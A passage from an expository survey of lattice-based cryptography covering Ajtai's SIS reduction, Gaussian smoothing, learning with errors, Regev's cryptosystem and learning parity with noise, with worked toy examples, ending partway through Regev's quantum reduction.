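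The solver can be much weaker than this. If it succeeds with probability only $n^{-c}$, the running time grows by a factor of at most $n^c$, and the constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ don't change. So even a solver that rarely works gives equally accurate answers on every lattice, because a proposed SIS solution, unlike a permanent, is easy to check with one matrix multiplication.

Ajtai's theorem reduces a problem on arbitrary lattices of dimension n to one on random lattices of a larger dimension m, so it is not a random self-reduction. A proof that SIS is hard for a 1,000-column matrix therefore assumes that lattice problems are hard in a dimension well below 1,000. The approximation factor weakens the guarantee further, and both losses matter a great deal at real key lengths.

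Cryptographic schemes often need a hard instance together with a secret solution, and Ajtai showed how to generate both. He draws the first m − 1 columns at random, picks a uniformly random subset of them, and sets the last column to minus the subset's sum modulo q. The resulting matrix is exponentially close to uniform, so the theorem still applies, but whoever generated it knows a solution with entries 0 and 1. Ajtai's later paper *Generating Hard Instances of the Short Basis Problem* showed how to generate a lattice of the same random class together with a short basis, which is more useful as a secret.

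### Noise that hides the lattice

The reduction must turn an arbitrary lattice into a uniformly random matrix and still be able to convert the solver's answer back into a short vector of the original lattice.

In 2004, Micciancio and Regev found a clean way to do both using Gaussian noise. *Average-case Hardness* (Regev and Verbin, 2004) gives a simplified version of Micciancio and Regev's proof with a weaker approximation factor.

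The proof begins with a cell of the lattice, the set of points $\beta_1b_1 + \dots + \beta_nb_n$ with every coefficient at least 0 and less than 1. Copies of the cell, shifted by lattice vectors, tile the space. We fold a point into the cell by writing it in terms of the basis and keeping only the fractional part of each coefficient, so 2.73 becomes 0.73 and −1.94 becomes 0.06. Folding moves a point by a lattice vector.

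Now draw a random point x with probability density proportional to

$$\rho_s(x) = e^{-\pi\|x\|^2/s^2}$$

and fold it. The width s is about 2.5 times the standard deviation in each coordinate. If s is very small, the folded point nearly always lies close to a corner of the cell. With a larger s, the noise spreads over many copies of the cell, and folding piles these copies on top of one another until the result is nearly flat. Fourier analysis gives the exact density of the folded point, as a multiple of the uniform density:

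$$1 + \sum_{w \in L^*,\, w \neq 0} e^{-\pi s^2\|w\|^2}\cos(2\pi\langle w, x\rangle),$$

where L* is the dual lattice. Each nonzero dual vector w adds a ripple to the flat density, with height $e^{-\pi s^2\|w\|^2}$. For the whole numbers on a line, which are their own dual, the largest ripples come from w = 1 and w = −1. Their combined height is 0.91 at s = 0.5, 0.086 at s = 1 and 0.000007 at s = 2.

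The smoothing parameter $\eta_\varepsilon(L)$ is the smallest width at which the heights of all the ripples add up to at most ε:

$$\eta_\varepsilon(L) = \min\Big\{s > 0 : \sum_{w \in L^*,\, w\neq 0} e^{-\pi s^2\|w\|^2} \le \varepsilon\Big\}.$$

At this width or above, the probability that the folded point lands in any given region differs from the uniform probability by at most ε/2. The proof takes $\varepsilon = n^{-\log n}$, which is negligible.

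The theorem depends on this smoothing. The fractional coefficients of a folded sample are n numbers between 0 and 1, and their distribution is almost exactly uniform whichever lattice the reduction started from. A lattice built to defeat every known algorithm produces practically the same distribution as an ordinary square grid. Regev describes this as all lattices looking the same after a small amount of noise.

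The noise must also be short, because the reduction uses it to build its answer. For this ε, the smoothing parameter lies between $\lambda_n/n$ and $\lambda_n\log n$, so noise just wide enough to hide the lattice is not much longer than the vectors that solve SIVP.

### From noise to a short lattice vector

Regev and Verbin set $q = 2^{2n}$ and $m = 4n^2$, and assume a solver that finds solutions with entries −1, 0 and 1. The reduction first runs the LLL algorithm so that the basis isn't unreasonably long. Write B for the matrix whose columns are the resulting basis vectors. One round then goes as follows:

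1. Draw m Gaussian samples $x_1, \dots, x_m$, with a width between two and four times the smoothing parameter.
2. Fold each $x_i$ into the cell to get $y_i$.
3. Divide each edge of the cell into q equal lengths, which cuts the cell into $q^n$ parts. Record the part containing $y_i$ as a list $a_i$ of n numbers from 0 to q − 1. These lists are the columns of A.
4. Run the solver on A. If it finds a solution z, continue, and otherwise give up on this round.
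5. Let $p_i = Ba_i/q$ be the corner of the part containing $y_i$, and output

$$v = \sum_{i=1}^m z_i\,(x_i - y_i + p_i).$$

The solver succeeds on A about as often as on a uniformly random matrix, because A is almost uniform. Each column is within statistical distance ε/2 of uniform, so the whole matrix is within mε/2, which is still negligible.

The output v is a lattice vector. Each $x_i - y_i$ is a lattice vector because folding moves points by lattice vectors. The corners contribute B(Az)/q, which is an integer combination of basis vectors because every entry of Az is a multiple of q.

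To see that v is short, write it as

$$v = \sum z_ix_i - \sum z_i(y_i - p_i).$$

The first sum adds at most m samples, each of length at most √n times the width of the noise, except with exponentially small probability. In the second sum, each $y_i - p_i$ is no longer than the diameter of one part. An LLL-reduced cell is at most about $n2^n\lambda_n$ across, so cutting each edge into $2^{2n}$ pieces makes these differences tiny. With a simple bound of $\sqrt n\,\lambda_n$ on the smoothing parameter, v has length at most of order $m \cdot \sqrt n \cdot \sqrt n\,\lambda_n$, or $n^3\lambda_n$.

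The 2 × 6 matrix A above came from one round of this procedure with q = 7, applied to the lattice generated by (2, 1) and (−1, 3). Suppose the reduction has only the bad basis $c_1 = (4, 9)$ and $c_2 = (5, 13)$. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 in each coordinate makes the folded density uniform to within 0.07%. Six samples gave:

| Sample | Coefficients of $c_1$ and $c_2$ | After folding | Column of A |
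|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, −0.7) | 2.73, −1.94 | 0.73, 0.06 | (5, 0) |
| (−2.3, 1.1) | −5.06, 3.59 | 0.94, 0.59 | (6, 4) |
| (0.6, 2.4) | −0.60, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.60 | (2, 4) |
| (3.1, 0.5) | 5.40, −3.70 | 0.40, 0.30 | (2, 2) |
| (−0.9, −1.8) | −0.39, 0.13 | 0.61, 0.13 | (4, 0) |
| (−1.4, 2.9) | −4.67, 3.46 | 0.33, 0.46 | (2, 3) |

The solution found earlier takes the second sample and subtracts the third and fifth. Folding removed the whole-number coefficients (−6, 3) from the second sample and (−1, 0) from each of the other two. Combining them gives (−6, 3) − (−1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (−4, 3). The corners add nothing here, because (6, 4) − (2, 4) − (4, 0) is exactly zero. The output is

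$$-4c_1 + 3c_2 = (-1, 3),$$

a lattice vector of length 3.16, while the basis vectors have lengths 9.85 and 13.93. With q = 7 the parts are about as long as the noise itself, so this result is luckier than the general bound. The real proof needs a much finer grid.

### Why the output isn't always zero

The proof assumes nothing about which solution the solver returns when there are several. The solver could always return solutions that make the samples cancel, so that v is zero, or solutions that keep producing vectors in the same direction, when SIVP requires n linearly independent vectors.

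The solver can't arrange this because its input contains only the columns, and many different samples lead to the same column. In the example, the point (1.1, −0.8) folds to the same place as the fifth sample, (−0.9, −1.8), because the two differ by the lattice vector (2, 1). If the reduction had drawn (1.1, −0.8) as its fifth sample, the matrix and the solver's answer would have been the same, but the reduction would have output (−3, 2) instead of (−1, 3).

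To turn this into a proof, we can imagine that the reduction draws the folded points first, runs the solver, and then chooses each $x_i$ from the points that fold to $y_i$. These points form a shifted copy of the lattice. If the reduction picks $x_i$ from them with probability proportional to $\rho_s$, a distribution called a discrete Gaussian, the final output has the same distribution as before. Sampling in this order needn't be efficient, because it happens only in the analysis.

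A hyperplane is a flat set of dimension n − 1. At least one entry of z is nonzero, say the first. With everything except $x_1$ fixed, v lies in a given hyperplane only if $x_1$ lies in a certain shifted copy of it. Regev and Verbin prove that this has probability below 0.9 if the width is at least √2 times the smoothing parameter. They multiply the Gaussian weights by a factor that equals 1 on the hyperplane and falls off on either side, so the factor's average is at least the probability of landing on the hyperplane. Multiplying by this factor narrows the Gaussian by √2 in one direction, which cuts its total weight to about 71%. Above the smoothing parameter, a sum over lattice points behaves almost exactly like the corresponding continuous integral, so the average is also about 0.71.

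As long as the vectors found so far don't span the whole space, each new vector therefore has at least a 10% chance of lying outside their span. In particular, v is nonzero at least 10% of the time. If the solver succeeds with probability $n^{-c}$, then $n^{c+2}$ rounds almost certainly yield n independent vectors.

The reduction doesn't know the smoothing parameter. The LLL basis determines $\lambda_n$ to within a factor of about $2^n$, so the reduction tries roughly n + 1.5 log₂ n widths, each double the last, and keeps the shortest set of independent vectors. It can prepare all its matrices in advance, so this version of the reduction is non-adaptive.

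### Ajtai's original proof

Ajtai's own proof, which Goldreich and colleagues sketch, gets its uniform columns by counting lattice points, without any noise. The procedure starts with n independent lattice vectors, the longest of length S. It uses them to build a large, nearly cubic box whose edges are lattice vectors of length about n³S, then cuts this box into $q^n$ small boxes. As long as S is far from optimal, even the small boxes are much bigger than a cell made from the shortest possible basis, so they all contain nearly the same number of lattice points. A random lattice point in the large box is therefore about equally likely to fall in any of the small boxes, and the index of the one it falls in can serve as a column of A.

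A SIS solution combines m random lattice points into a new lattice point within S/2 of some corner of the tiling by the large box. Subtracting this corner, which is also a lattice point, leaves a lattice vector of length at most S/2, which replaces the longest of the n vectors. The procedure then repeats with the new set. The reduction is adaptive because each round's box depends on the solver's earlier answers.

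The procedure stops making progress when the small boxes are no longer large compared with the lattice's cell. Goldreich and colleagues put the approximation factor at about qn⁶, for a problem equivalent to SIVP up to polynomial factors. Their conditions also force q to be at least of order n⁵ log n, so the factor is no better than about n¹¹. In dimension 100, this would be 10²², while LLL already guarantees a factor of about 8 × 10¹⁴, so the theorem would give no useful security guarantee at that size. Gaussian noise gives a smaller factor because it hides the lattice at a width close to $\lambda_n$ and doesn't need boxes containing huge numbers of lattice points.

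### From a large polynomial to a nearly linear factor

A smaller factor means a safer assumption, because approximating within n is at least as hard as approximating within n¹¹. In 1997, Jin-Yi Cai and Ajay Nerurkar reduced the factor for SIVP to $n^{3+\varepsilon}$ for any ε > 0. In 2002, Micciancio reached about $n^{2.5}$ for the related problem of estimating the covering radius, the greatest distance from any point of space to the lattice. In 2004, Micciancio and Regev obtained n times a power of log n for both SIVP and GapSVP.

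Regev and Verbin explain the last of these results as three improvements to their simplified proof:

- The first is the tighter bound of $\lambda_n\log n$ on the smoothing parameter, in place of $\sqrt n\,\lambda_n$. This lowers the factor from n³ to about $n^{2.5}$.
- The second takes account of cancellation. The samples in the output point in different directions, so the length of their sum grows like √m instead of m. With m = 4n², this saves another factor of n and leaves about $n^{1.5}$.
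- The third is to work in stages, as Ajtai did, replacing long vectors with shorter ones. The simplified proof needs an exponentially large q because an LLL-reduced cell can be exponentially long. Starting each stage from the previous stage's shorter vectors allows q = n¹⁰. Since m only has to exceed $n\log_2 q$, it falls from about n² to about n log n, and the factor falls to about n.

The third improvement makes the reduction adaptive again. Ignoring logarithms, the final factor is √n times the length of the solver's solutions. A solution with entries −1, 0 and 1 has length at most √m, which is about √n when m is about n log n. Slightly larger entries also work, and they lengthen the output only in proportion.

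The proof also works if the reduction cuts the edges of the cell into different numbers of pieces. Using n different primes $p_1, \dots, p_n$ turns the n equations modulo q into one equation modulo their product N. So finding a small nonzero solution to a single random equation

$$z_1a_1 + \dots + z_ma_m = 0 \pmod N$$

is also as hard as worst-case lattice problems, for suitable N and m. This looks a lot like the knapsack problem behind Merkle and Hellman's broken cipher. The difference is that their public numbers were a disguised superincreasing list, while these are uniformly random.

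Allowing the reduction more time lowers the factor further. *Lattice Problems Beyond Polynomial Time* (2022) gives a reduction that runs in time $2^{\varepsilon n}$, for a small constant ε, and reaches a factor of about √n. Because the reduction itself takes exponential time, the assumption must rule out algorithms that solve GapSVP at this factor in time $2^{\varepsilon n}$, not just polynomial-time ones. The fastest known algorithms don't contradict this stronger assumption, since at a factor of √n they still take time exponential in n.

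### SIS over the integers

In *Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for SIS over Integers* (March 2026), Draziotis and Gkogkou considered a version of SIS without the modulus. The entries of A are random whole numbers from 0 to Q − 1, and the solver must find a nonzero z with Az = 0 exactly and every entry between −β and β. They take m = n(n + 1) columns. Siegel's lemma, another counting argument, then guarantees a solution with entries of size at most $(mQ)^{1/n}$. If Q is polynomial in n, this bound tends to 1, so β = 2 is enough for large n.

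They conclude that a solver for random instances of this problem gives an algorithm for SIVP within a factor of about $n^{1.5}$. Their proof closely follows the Gaussian argument, folding noise into a cell, cutting each edge into Q pieces and combining the samples. The corners now cancel exactly, so the algorithm does not need to compute them.

The theorem covers every integer lattice, but the proof as written has a gap. It sets Q to about n√m times the largest entry M of the lattice basis, and later assumes Q is polynomial in n. This is true only if M is polynomial in n, but a lattice basis can have much larger entries.

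A simpler argument avoids the problem. We draw an ordinary SIS matrix with entries from 0 to q − 1, for a suitable polynomial q, and give it to the exact solver with Q = q. Any exact solution of Az = 0 is also a solution modulo q, so the exact solver solves ordinary SIS. Micciancio and Regev's theorem then applies to every lattice. The solutions have about n² entries of size at most 2, so their length is at most about 2n. Multiplying by √n gives $n^{1.5}$, the same factor as before.

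Draziotis and Gkogkou argue that the modular reduction can't be used as a black box here, because turning modular solutions into exact ones would require q to be larger than m(Q − 1)β, and a random matrix with entries below Q would then be far from uniform modulo q. This is correct, but it concerns using a modular solver to solve the exact problem. To prove that the exact problem is hard, we only need to use an exact solver to solve the modular problem, a direction they call immediate.

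SIS therefore remains hard on average without the modulus, under the same kind of worst-case assumption. The modulus matters much more for learning with errors, the problem behind most lattice encryption. Draziotis and Gkogkou cite earlier work showing that, without the modulus, efficient algorithms recover the secret under plausible conditions on the noise.

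## The learning with errors problem and encryption built on it

Ajtai's SIS problem supports hash functions and digital signatures but gives no direct way to encrypt. The SIS hash maps many short vectors x to the same value Ax, so someone who receives Ax can't tell which x the sender used. Public-key encryption needs published numbers that determine a single hidden solution. The Berkeley lecture notes *Lattices, Learning with Errors and Post-Quantum Cryptography* explain that a random SIS instance has many short solutions, while an instance of the learning with errors (LWE) problem has only one, planted by whoever created the instance.

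### The Ajtai–Dwork cryptosystem

The first public-key cryptosystem with a worst-case guarantee came before LWE. Ajtai and Dwork (1996), in *A Public-Key Cryptosystem with Worst-Case/Average-Case Equivalence*, based it on unique-SVP, the shortest vector problem on lattices with one unusually short vector.

The private key is a random vector u of length at most 1. The points x whose inner product with u is a whole number form a stack of parallel hyperplanes. The public key contains n³ random points very close to these hyperplanes, and n more that span a cell.

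- To encrypt a 0, the sender adds up a random subset of the n³ points and folds the sum into the cell. The result is still close to a hyperplane.
- To encrypt a 1, the sender picks a random point in the cell.
- To decrypt x, the receiver computes ⟨x, u⟩ and reads 0 if it is within 1/n of a whole number, and 1 otherwise.

A random point is that close to a hyperplane with probability 2/n, so the receiver misreads a few 1s. A later variant removes these errors.

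The connection to lattices comes from the dual lattice, whose points all have whole-number inner products with any vector u in the original lattice and therefore lie on the hyperplanes. Given a lattice with an unusually short vector u, the reduction adds noise to random dual points to produce something that looks like a public key. A program that can tell encrypted 0s from encrypted 1s can then be used to find the hyperplanes, and therefore u. The original proof requires every lattice vector up to n⁸ times as long as u to be parallel to u (Ajtai and Dwork, 2007, *The First and Fourth Public-Key Cryptosystems with Worst-Case/Average-Case Equivalence*). Most lattices have no such u, so the assumption concerns only a special class of lattices.

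Nguyen and Stern, in *Cryptanalysis of the Ajtai-Dwork Cryptosystem*, attacked the scheme at practical sizes. They used lattice reduction to find combinations of the public points, with small integer coefficients, that sum to nearly zero. Each public point $v_i$ has an inner product with u close to some unknown integer $V_i$. For each combination they found, the same combination of the $V_i$ is an integer close to zero, so it must be zero. Enough of these equations determine all the $V_i$ up to sign, and solving a linear system then gives u.

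For n = 8, this attack recovered the private key in about three and a half hours on a 170 MHz workstation. For n = 32, Nguyen and Stern estimated that it would take less than 100 days on one machine. At that size, the public key already took up 20 megabytes, and each bit of message needed 6,144 bits of ciphertext. They also proved that anyone who can approximate the closest vector within a factor of about $n^{1.33}$ can distinguish encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1, so breaking the scheme isn't NP-hard unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

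The attack is consistent with the security proof, which gives no protection at these sizes. In dimension 32, n⁸ is about a trillion, while LLL is guaranteed to find a vector at most about 46,000 times as long as the shortest. Any vector that short must be parallel to u, so LLL solves the worst-case problem. The same argument works up to about dimension 109.

*New Lattice Based Cryptographic Constructions* (Regev, 2018; first appeared in 2003) lowered the factor to about $n^{1.5}$, but its system still relied on unique-SVP and had keys about as large. In 2005, Regev replaced the hyperplanes with linear equations modulo $q$.

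### Linear equations with small errors

LWE has three parameters: the number of unknowns n, a modulus q, and a distribution χ of errors that are small compared with q. The secret s is a list of n numbers from 0 to q − 1. A sample is a pair (a, b), where a is a uniformly random list of n such numbers and

$$b = \langle a, s\rangle + e \pmod q,$$

with a fresh error e from χ each time. The problem comes in two versions:

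- Search: given many samples with the same random secret s, find s.
- Decision: given many pairs, determine whether they are LWE samples with a common random secret or whether every b is uniformly random and unrelated to a.

Here are five samples with q = 97, s = (3, 5) and errors of −1, 0 or 1. An attacker sees only the first and last columns.

| a | ⟨a, s⟩ mod 97 | Error | b |
|---|---|---|---|
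| (12, 35) | 17 | 1 | 18 |
| (50, 21) | 61 | −1 | 60 |
| (7, 88) | 73 | 0 | 73 |
| (64, 9) | 43 | 1 | 44 |
| (81, 40) | 55 | −1 | 54 |

Without the errors, the first two rows, $12s_1 + 35s_2 = 17$ and $50s_1 + 21s_2 = 61$ modulo 97, would be enough to find $s_1$ and $s_2$. Multiply the first equation by 21 and the second by 35. Subtracting the second from the first then eliminates $s_2$ and leaves $54s_1 = 65$. Multiplying by 9, the inverse of 54, gives $s_1 = 3$, and then $s_2 = 5$.

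With the right-hand sides 18 and 60, the same steps give $54s_1 = 24$ and the answer (22, 29), far from the secret. Elimination multiplied the two errors by 21 and 35 before combining them, so two errors of size 1 became one of size 56.

With two unknowns, we can still try all nine combinations of errors in the first two rows and check each candidate secret against the other three rows. Only (3, 5) fits them. With 500 unknowns, there would be $3^{500}$ combinations, or about $10^{238}$.

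Errors this small allow an algebraic attack when samples are plentiful. An error of −1, 0 or 1 satisfies e(e − 1)(e + 1) = 0, and replacing e by b − ⟨a, s⟩ gives an exact cubic equation in the secret. Sanjeev Arora and Rong Ge observed that an attacker can treat each product of secret entries as a new unknown and solve the resulting linear equations by ordinary elimination. For n = 500 this requires about 21 million unknowns and at least as many samples. Larger errors raise the degree of the equation and quickly make the method impractical.

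*On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (Regev, 2024) is the revised version of the 2005 paper that introduced LWE. It uses rounded Gaussian errors of width αq, where α is a small fraction. If αq is more than 2√n, a quantum reduction shows that LWE is at least as hard as approximating GapSVP and SIVP to within a factor of about n/α in the worst case.

LWE is itself a lattice problem. Given m samples, consider all vectors $(\langle a_1, x\rangle, \dots, \langle a_m, x\rangle)$ for integer vectors x, together with every vector that differs from one of these by multiples of q in each coordinate. These vectors form an m-dimensional lattice, which is random because the $a_i$ are. The vector of right-hand sides $(b_1, \dots, b_m)$ is a lattice point plus the errors, so finding the secret is an instance of bounded distance decoding. In the example, the target is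 (18, 60, 73, 44, 54), and the nearest lattice point is (17, 61, 73, 43, 55), at distance 2. Every nonzero vector in this lattice is longer than 4, so no other lattice point is as close. In the decision version, the task is to determine whether the target is near the lattice at all.

A SIS solver can distinguish LWE samples from random ones. Given the matrix A with columns $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the solver finds a short nonzero vector z with Az = 0 modulo q. If the $b_i$ come from LWE samples, the secret cancels in $\sum z_ib_i$, leaving the small sum $\sum z_ie_i$. If the $b_i$ are random, $\sum z_ib_i$ is uniformly random. LWE is therefore no harder than SIS with suitable parameters. The only known reduction in the other direction is quantum.

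### Random secrets and the power of a distinguisher

LWE has a random self-reduction much like the one for discrete logarithms. For any list t of n numbers, we can replace each sample (a, b) by (a, b + ⟨a, t⟩). This changes the secret from s to s + t and leaves the errors the same. In the example with t = (40, 90), the sample (12, 35), 18 becomes (12, 35), 59, which is a sample for the secret (43, 95) with the same error of 1. If t is uniformly random, so is s + t, whatever s was. We can therefore recover any secret with a solver that works for only a small share of secrets, by trying new random shifts, subtracting t from each answer and checking the result against fresh samples until one passes.

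Regev proves the same for the decision version. Suppose that for a fraction $n^{-c_1}$ of secrets, a program answers "yes" on LWE samples and on random pairs at rates that differ by at least $n^{-c_2}$. To test an unknown source, we draw $n^{c_1+1}$ random shifts t. For each shift, we run the program many times on shifted samples from the source and on random pairs, and compare how often it answers "yes". Shifting random pairs leaves them random, so if the source is random, the two rates agree for every shift, up to sampling error. If the source is LWE with any secret, at least one shift almost certainly produces a secret for which the program works, and the rates differ for that shift.

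This makes LWE with a random secret as hard as LWE with the worst secret, but the vectors a and the errors were already random. The argument doesn't involve arbitrary lattices, and connecting LWE to them requires Regev's much longer reduction.

A second elementary argument turns a distinguisher into a solver. Assume that q is prime, and guess that the first entry of the secret is k. For each sample, draw a fresh random number l, add l to the first entry of a, and add lk to b. The new right-hand side equals

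$$\langle a', s\rangle + e + l(k - s_1),$$

where a′ is the new vector. If the guess is right, the last term vanishes and the result is an ordinary LWE sample. If it is wrong, $k - s_1$ is nonzero, and because q is prime, multiplying it by a random l gives a uniformly random number. Knowing a′ doesn't reveal l, since the original first entry was random as well. The pairs are then completely random, and the distinguisher will report the difference.

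For instance, with the first sample and l = 20, the new vector is (32, 35), and its inner product with the secret is 77. The correct guess, 3, gives a right-hand side of 18 + 60 = 78, so the error is still 1. The guess 4 gives 18 + 80 = 98, which is 1 modulo 97 and implies an error of 21.

Testing every k for every entry takes at most nq rounds, whereas trying every secret would take $q^n$. In the toy example, that is 194 rounds instead of 9,409. The argument is efficient only if q is polynomial in n, but later work extended the equivalence to almost any modulus. The equivalence means that if finding the secret is hard, LWE samples are indistinguishable from random numbers, which is far more useful for hiding a message.

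### Encrypting one bit

In Regev's cryptosystem, the private key is the secret s and the public key is a list of m LWE samples. The five samples above can serve as a small public key.

1. The sender picks a random subset of the samples, say the first, fourth and fifth, and adds them up modulo 97. The vectors sum to (60, 84) and the right-hand sides to 19.
2. To encrypt a 0, the sender transmits (60, 84) and 19. To encrypt a 1, the sender first adds 48, which is q/2 rounded down, and transmits (60, 84) and 67.
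3. The receiver computes 3 · 60 + 5 · 84 = 600, which is 18 modulo 97, and subtracts it from the last number. The result is 1 for the encrypted 0 and 49 for the encrypted 1.
4. The receiver reads 0 if the result is closer to 0 than to 48 modulo 97, and 1 otherwise.

The subtraction leaves only the message and the sum of the chosen errors, which here is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Decryption works as long as the error sum stays below q/4 in absolute value, or about 24 here. If thirty samples each had an error of 1, the receiver would read an encrypted 0 as a 1, because the errors would add up to 30.

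Regev chooses a prime q between n² and 2n², m slightly more than $(n+1)\log_2 q$, and α about $1/(\sqrt n\log^2 n)$. Errors of opposite sign partly cancel, so their total grows only like √m, and the chance that it reaches q/4 is negligible. The errors can't be much smaller, because the worst-case theorem holds only for widths above 2√n.

The security proof imagines a fake public key made of random pairs with no secret behind them. If LWE is hard, no efficient attacker can tell it from a real one. But encryption with the fake key hides the message from everyone. If there are many more subsets than possible sums, the sum of a random subset is almost uniformly distributed, and adding 48 to a uniformly random number changes nothing. The average statistical distance from uniform is at most

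$$\sqrt{q^{n+1}/2^m}.$$

For n = 2 and q = 97, five samples are far too few, but with 40 the bound is about 0.001 and the total error still almost never reaches 24. So an attacker who could read messages encrypted with real keys would fail with fake ones, and that difference in success would distinguish LWE samples from random pairs. The two reductions above could then turn the attacker's program into one that finds any LWE secret.

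The proof covers only eavesdroppers. An attacker who can get chosen ciphertexts decrypted can easily break the scheme. If the attacker submits ciphertexts with the vector (1, 0) and different last numbers, the decrypted bit changes from 0 to 1 as the last number passes 27. This change happens at $s_1 + 24$, so $s_1$ is 3. Later LWE schemes withstand such attacks.

Regev's public keys are much smaller than Ajtai and Dwork's. For n = 500, his parameters give a key of about 10 megabytes, while Nguyen and Stern's formula for the Ajtai–Dwork key gives 35 terabytes. If all users share the same random vectors a, each public key contains only the numbers b and shrinks to about 20 kilobytes. At the same n, Regev's ciphertext takes about 9,000 bits per message bit. In 2008, Peikert, Vaikuntanathan and Waters reduced the ciphertext to a constant number of bits per message bit.

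Another variant, by Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev, draws the secret from the same distribution as the errors. This is no easier to break, because an attacker can convert ordinary LWE samples into this form. The attacker uses n of them to eliminate s from the rest, and the errors in those n samples become the new secret. With a small secret, n samples are enough for a public key. NIST's ML-KEM standard follows this pattern but uses structured lattices. Plain LWE uses unstructured lattices, and CIRG regards Anthropic's failure to find a better attack on those as meaningful evidence for the security of systems based on them.

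### Learning parity with noise

With q = 2, LWE becomes an older problem, learning parity with noise (LPN). The secret is a string of n bits. Each sample gives the parity of a random subset of them, and that parity is wrong with probability η below one half.

Elimination fails here because adding equations also combines their errors. If each bit is wrong independently with probability $\eta$, the sum of $k$ bits is correct with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-2\eta)^k$. With a noise rate of 10% and sums of 100 equations, the advantage over a coin flip is about one in ten billion, and an attacker would need more than $10^{19}$ such sums to learn one bit of the secret. Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found an algorithm that uses much shorter sums, but it still takes $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ time and as many samples.

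Regev's theorem doesn't cover LPN, which looks like the simplest case of LWE, because the theorem requires q to be more than 2√n. Regev wrote that proving hardness for smaller moduli seemed to need substantially new ideas, and that the failure to prove it might even mean the problem is easier than people believe.

The natural worst-case version of LPN starts from an arbitrary binary matrix A with m rows and n columns. Its codewords are the vectors As modulo 2, and the task is to recover s from a codeword with some bits flipped. To turn this into LPN, a reduction can add up random sets of w rows, along with the matching bits of the noisy codeword. The sums look uniformly random only if w is at least about n/log n, and adding that many bits greatly increases the noise. For example, adding 100 bits that each have a 5% chance of being flipped gives a noise rate of 49.999%.

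In 2019, Zvika Brakerski and colleagues gave a worst-case to average-case reduction for learning parity with noise (LPN), but it starts from a decoding problem with a noise rate of about $\log^2 n/n$, and that problem is already easy at $\log n/n$. The resulting LPN instances have noise within $1/\mathrm{poly}(n)$ of one half. In 2021, Yu Yu and Jiang Zhang showed that LPN is hard at constant noise rates under a stronger assumption about subexponential algorithms. Neither result is enough for public-key encryption. Michael Alekhnovich's scheme needs noise of about $1/\sqrt n$, and *Beyond LWE* (2026) describes the existing foundation as covering only the extremes of the noise range. *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (2026) points out that these reductions don't even rule out a quasipolynomial-time algorithm for LPN at the noise rates cryptographers use.

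### An either-or theorem for low noise

Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, reach the noise rates that encryption needs by weakening one requirement. They argue that the sums of rows don't have to be close to uniform, as long as no efficient algorithm can distinguish them from uniform. Each sum then needs far fewer rows, so the noise grows much less.

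Suppose an efficient algorithm solves LPN with t samples and noise $n^{-\alpha}$, for a constant α < 1. Choose β > 0 with α + β < 1, and let m be about $t^2n^{2\beta}$. Then there are two efficient algorithms S and D such that, for every m × n binary matrix A, at least one of the following holds:

- S decodes codewords of A from random noise of rate $n^{-(\alpha+\beta)}$.
- D distinguishes the sum of $n^\beta$ random rows of A from a uniformly random vector. This amounts to recognizing noisy codewords of the dual code, which consists of the vectors orthogonal to every codeword of A.

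The proof runs the LPN solver on a matrix whose t rows are sums of $n^\beta$ rows of A. Let ε be the solver's success probability on truly random matrices. If it still succeeds at least half as often on the sums, S can use the solver to decode, since adding $n^\beta$ noisy bits raises the noise from $n^{-(\alpha+\beta)}$ to about $n^{-\alpha}$. Otherwise, replacing the t random rows by sums one at a time lowers the success rate by more than ε/2 in total. The average replacement then lowers it by at least ε/(2t), and D uses this drop to recognize a sum.

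LPN errors must be independent, but two sums that share a row of A also share that row's error. When m is as large as $t^2n^{2\beta}$, such overlaps are rare, and S guesses the correct values for the few sums affected.

For α = 1/2, the theorem covers Alekhnovich's public-key encryption. Its security then rests on the assumption that, for every pair of efficient algorithms S and D, there is a matrix on which both fail. Aggarwal and colleagues call this assumption non-standard and know of no independent study of it. Their theorem allows a worst-case matrix but requires random noise, whereas the reductions of 2019 and 2021 handle any pattern of errors up to a given number. Aggarwal and colleagues expect their result to extend to such errors but could not prove it.

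The assumption is also quantitatively weaker than it first looks. The best known algorithms take time $\exp(O(n^{1/2-\beta}))$ for S's task and $\exp(O(n^\beta))$ for D's, and an attacker needs only the faster of the two. One of the paper's parameter choices is β = 0.45, for which the faster algorithm takes $\exp(O(n^{0.05}))$, and $n^{0.05}$ is less than 2 for every n up to a million. The best choice is β = 1/4, where both take $\exp(O(n^{1/4}))$. The fastest known attacks on LPN at this noise rate take $2^{O(\sqrt n)}$, so even if the best known algorithms for both tasks are optimal, the theorem accounts for only part of LPN's apparent difficulty.

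## Regev's reduction from worst-case lattice problems

LWE with larger moduli has a much stronger guarantee than any known for LPN. Regev proved in 2005 that when the error width αq is greater than 2√n, any efficient algorithm that finds the secret from polynomially many samples can be turned into an efficient quantum algorithm that approximates GapSVP and SIVP to within a factor of about n/α on every n-dimensional lattice.

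Regev's cryptosystem uses α of about 1/√n, ignoring logarithms, so its security depends on worst-case lattice problems being hard to approximate within a factor of about $n^{1.5}$. Larger errors relative to q would give a smaller factor and a safer assumption, but decryption would start to fail.

The cryptosystem runs on ordinary computers, but the reduction in its security proof is a quantum algorithm. Its security therefore rests on the conjecture that even quantum computers can't efficiently approximate these problems to within small polynomial factors. Regev wrote that the only evidence for this was that no known quantum algorithm beat the classical ones, and added in a footnote that, if forced to guess, he would say it was true. Quantum algorithms for exact SVP now have a slightly smaller exponent than classical ones, but they still take exponential time.

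### From wide samples to narrow ones

The reduction uses discrete Gaussian samples, which are random lattice vectors v chosen with probability proportional to $e^{-\pi\|v\|^2/r^2}$. Their length is at most about r√n, where r is the width of the Gaussian. If r is small enough, a modest number of samples contains n short independent vectors, which solve SIVP. Such narrow samples are hard to produce for an arbitrary lattice.

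Very wide samples are easy to produce. We run LLL, draw Gaussian noise of exponentially large width, and move each point to the corner of the cell that contains it. The cell is tiny compared with the noise, so the corners have almost exactly the right distribution. The reduction then narrows the samples in rounds:

1. Start with $n^c$ samples of width r, for some constant c.
2. Combine the samples with the LWE solver to make a decoder for the dual lattice. Given any point within αq/r of the dual lattice, the decoder finds the nearest dual vector.
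3. Use the decoder in a quantum computation that outputs one sample of width r√n/(αq). Repeat this $n^c$ times.
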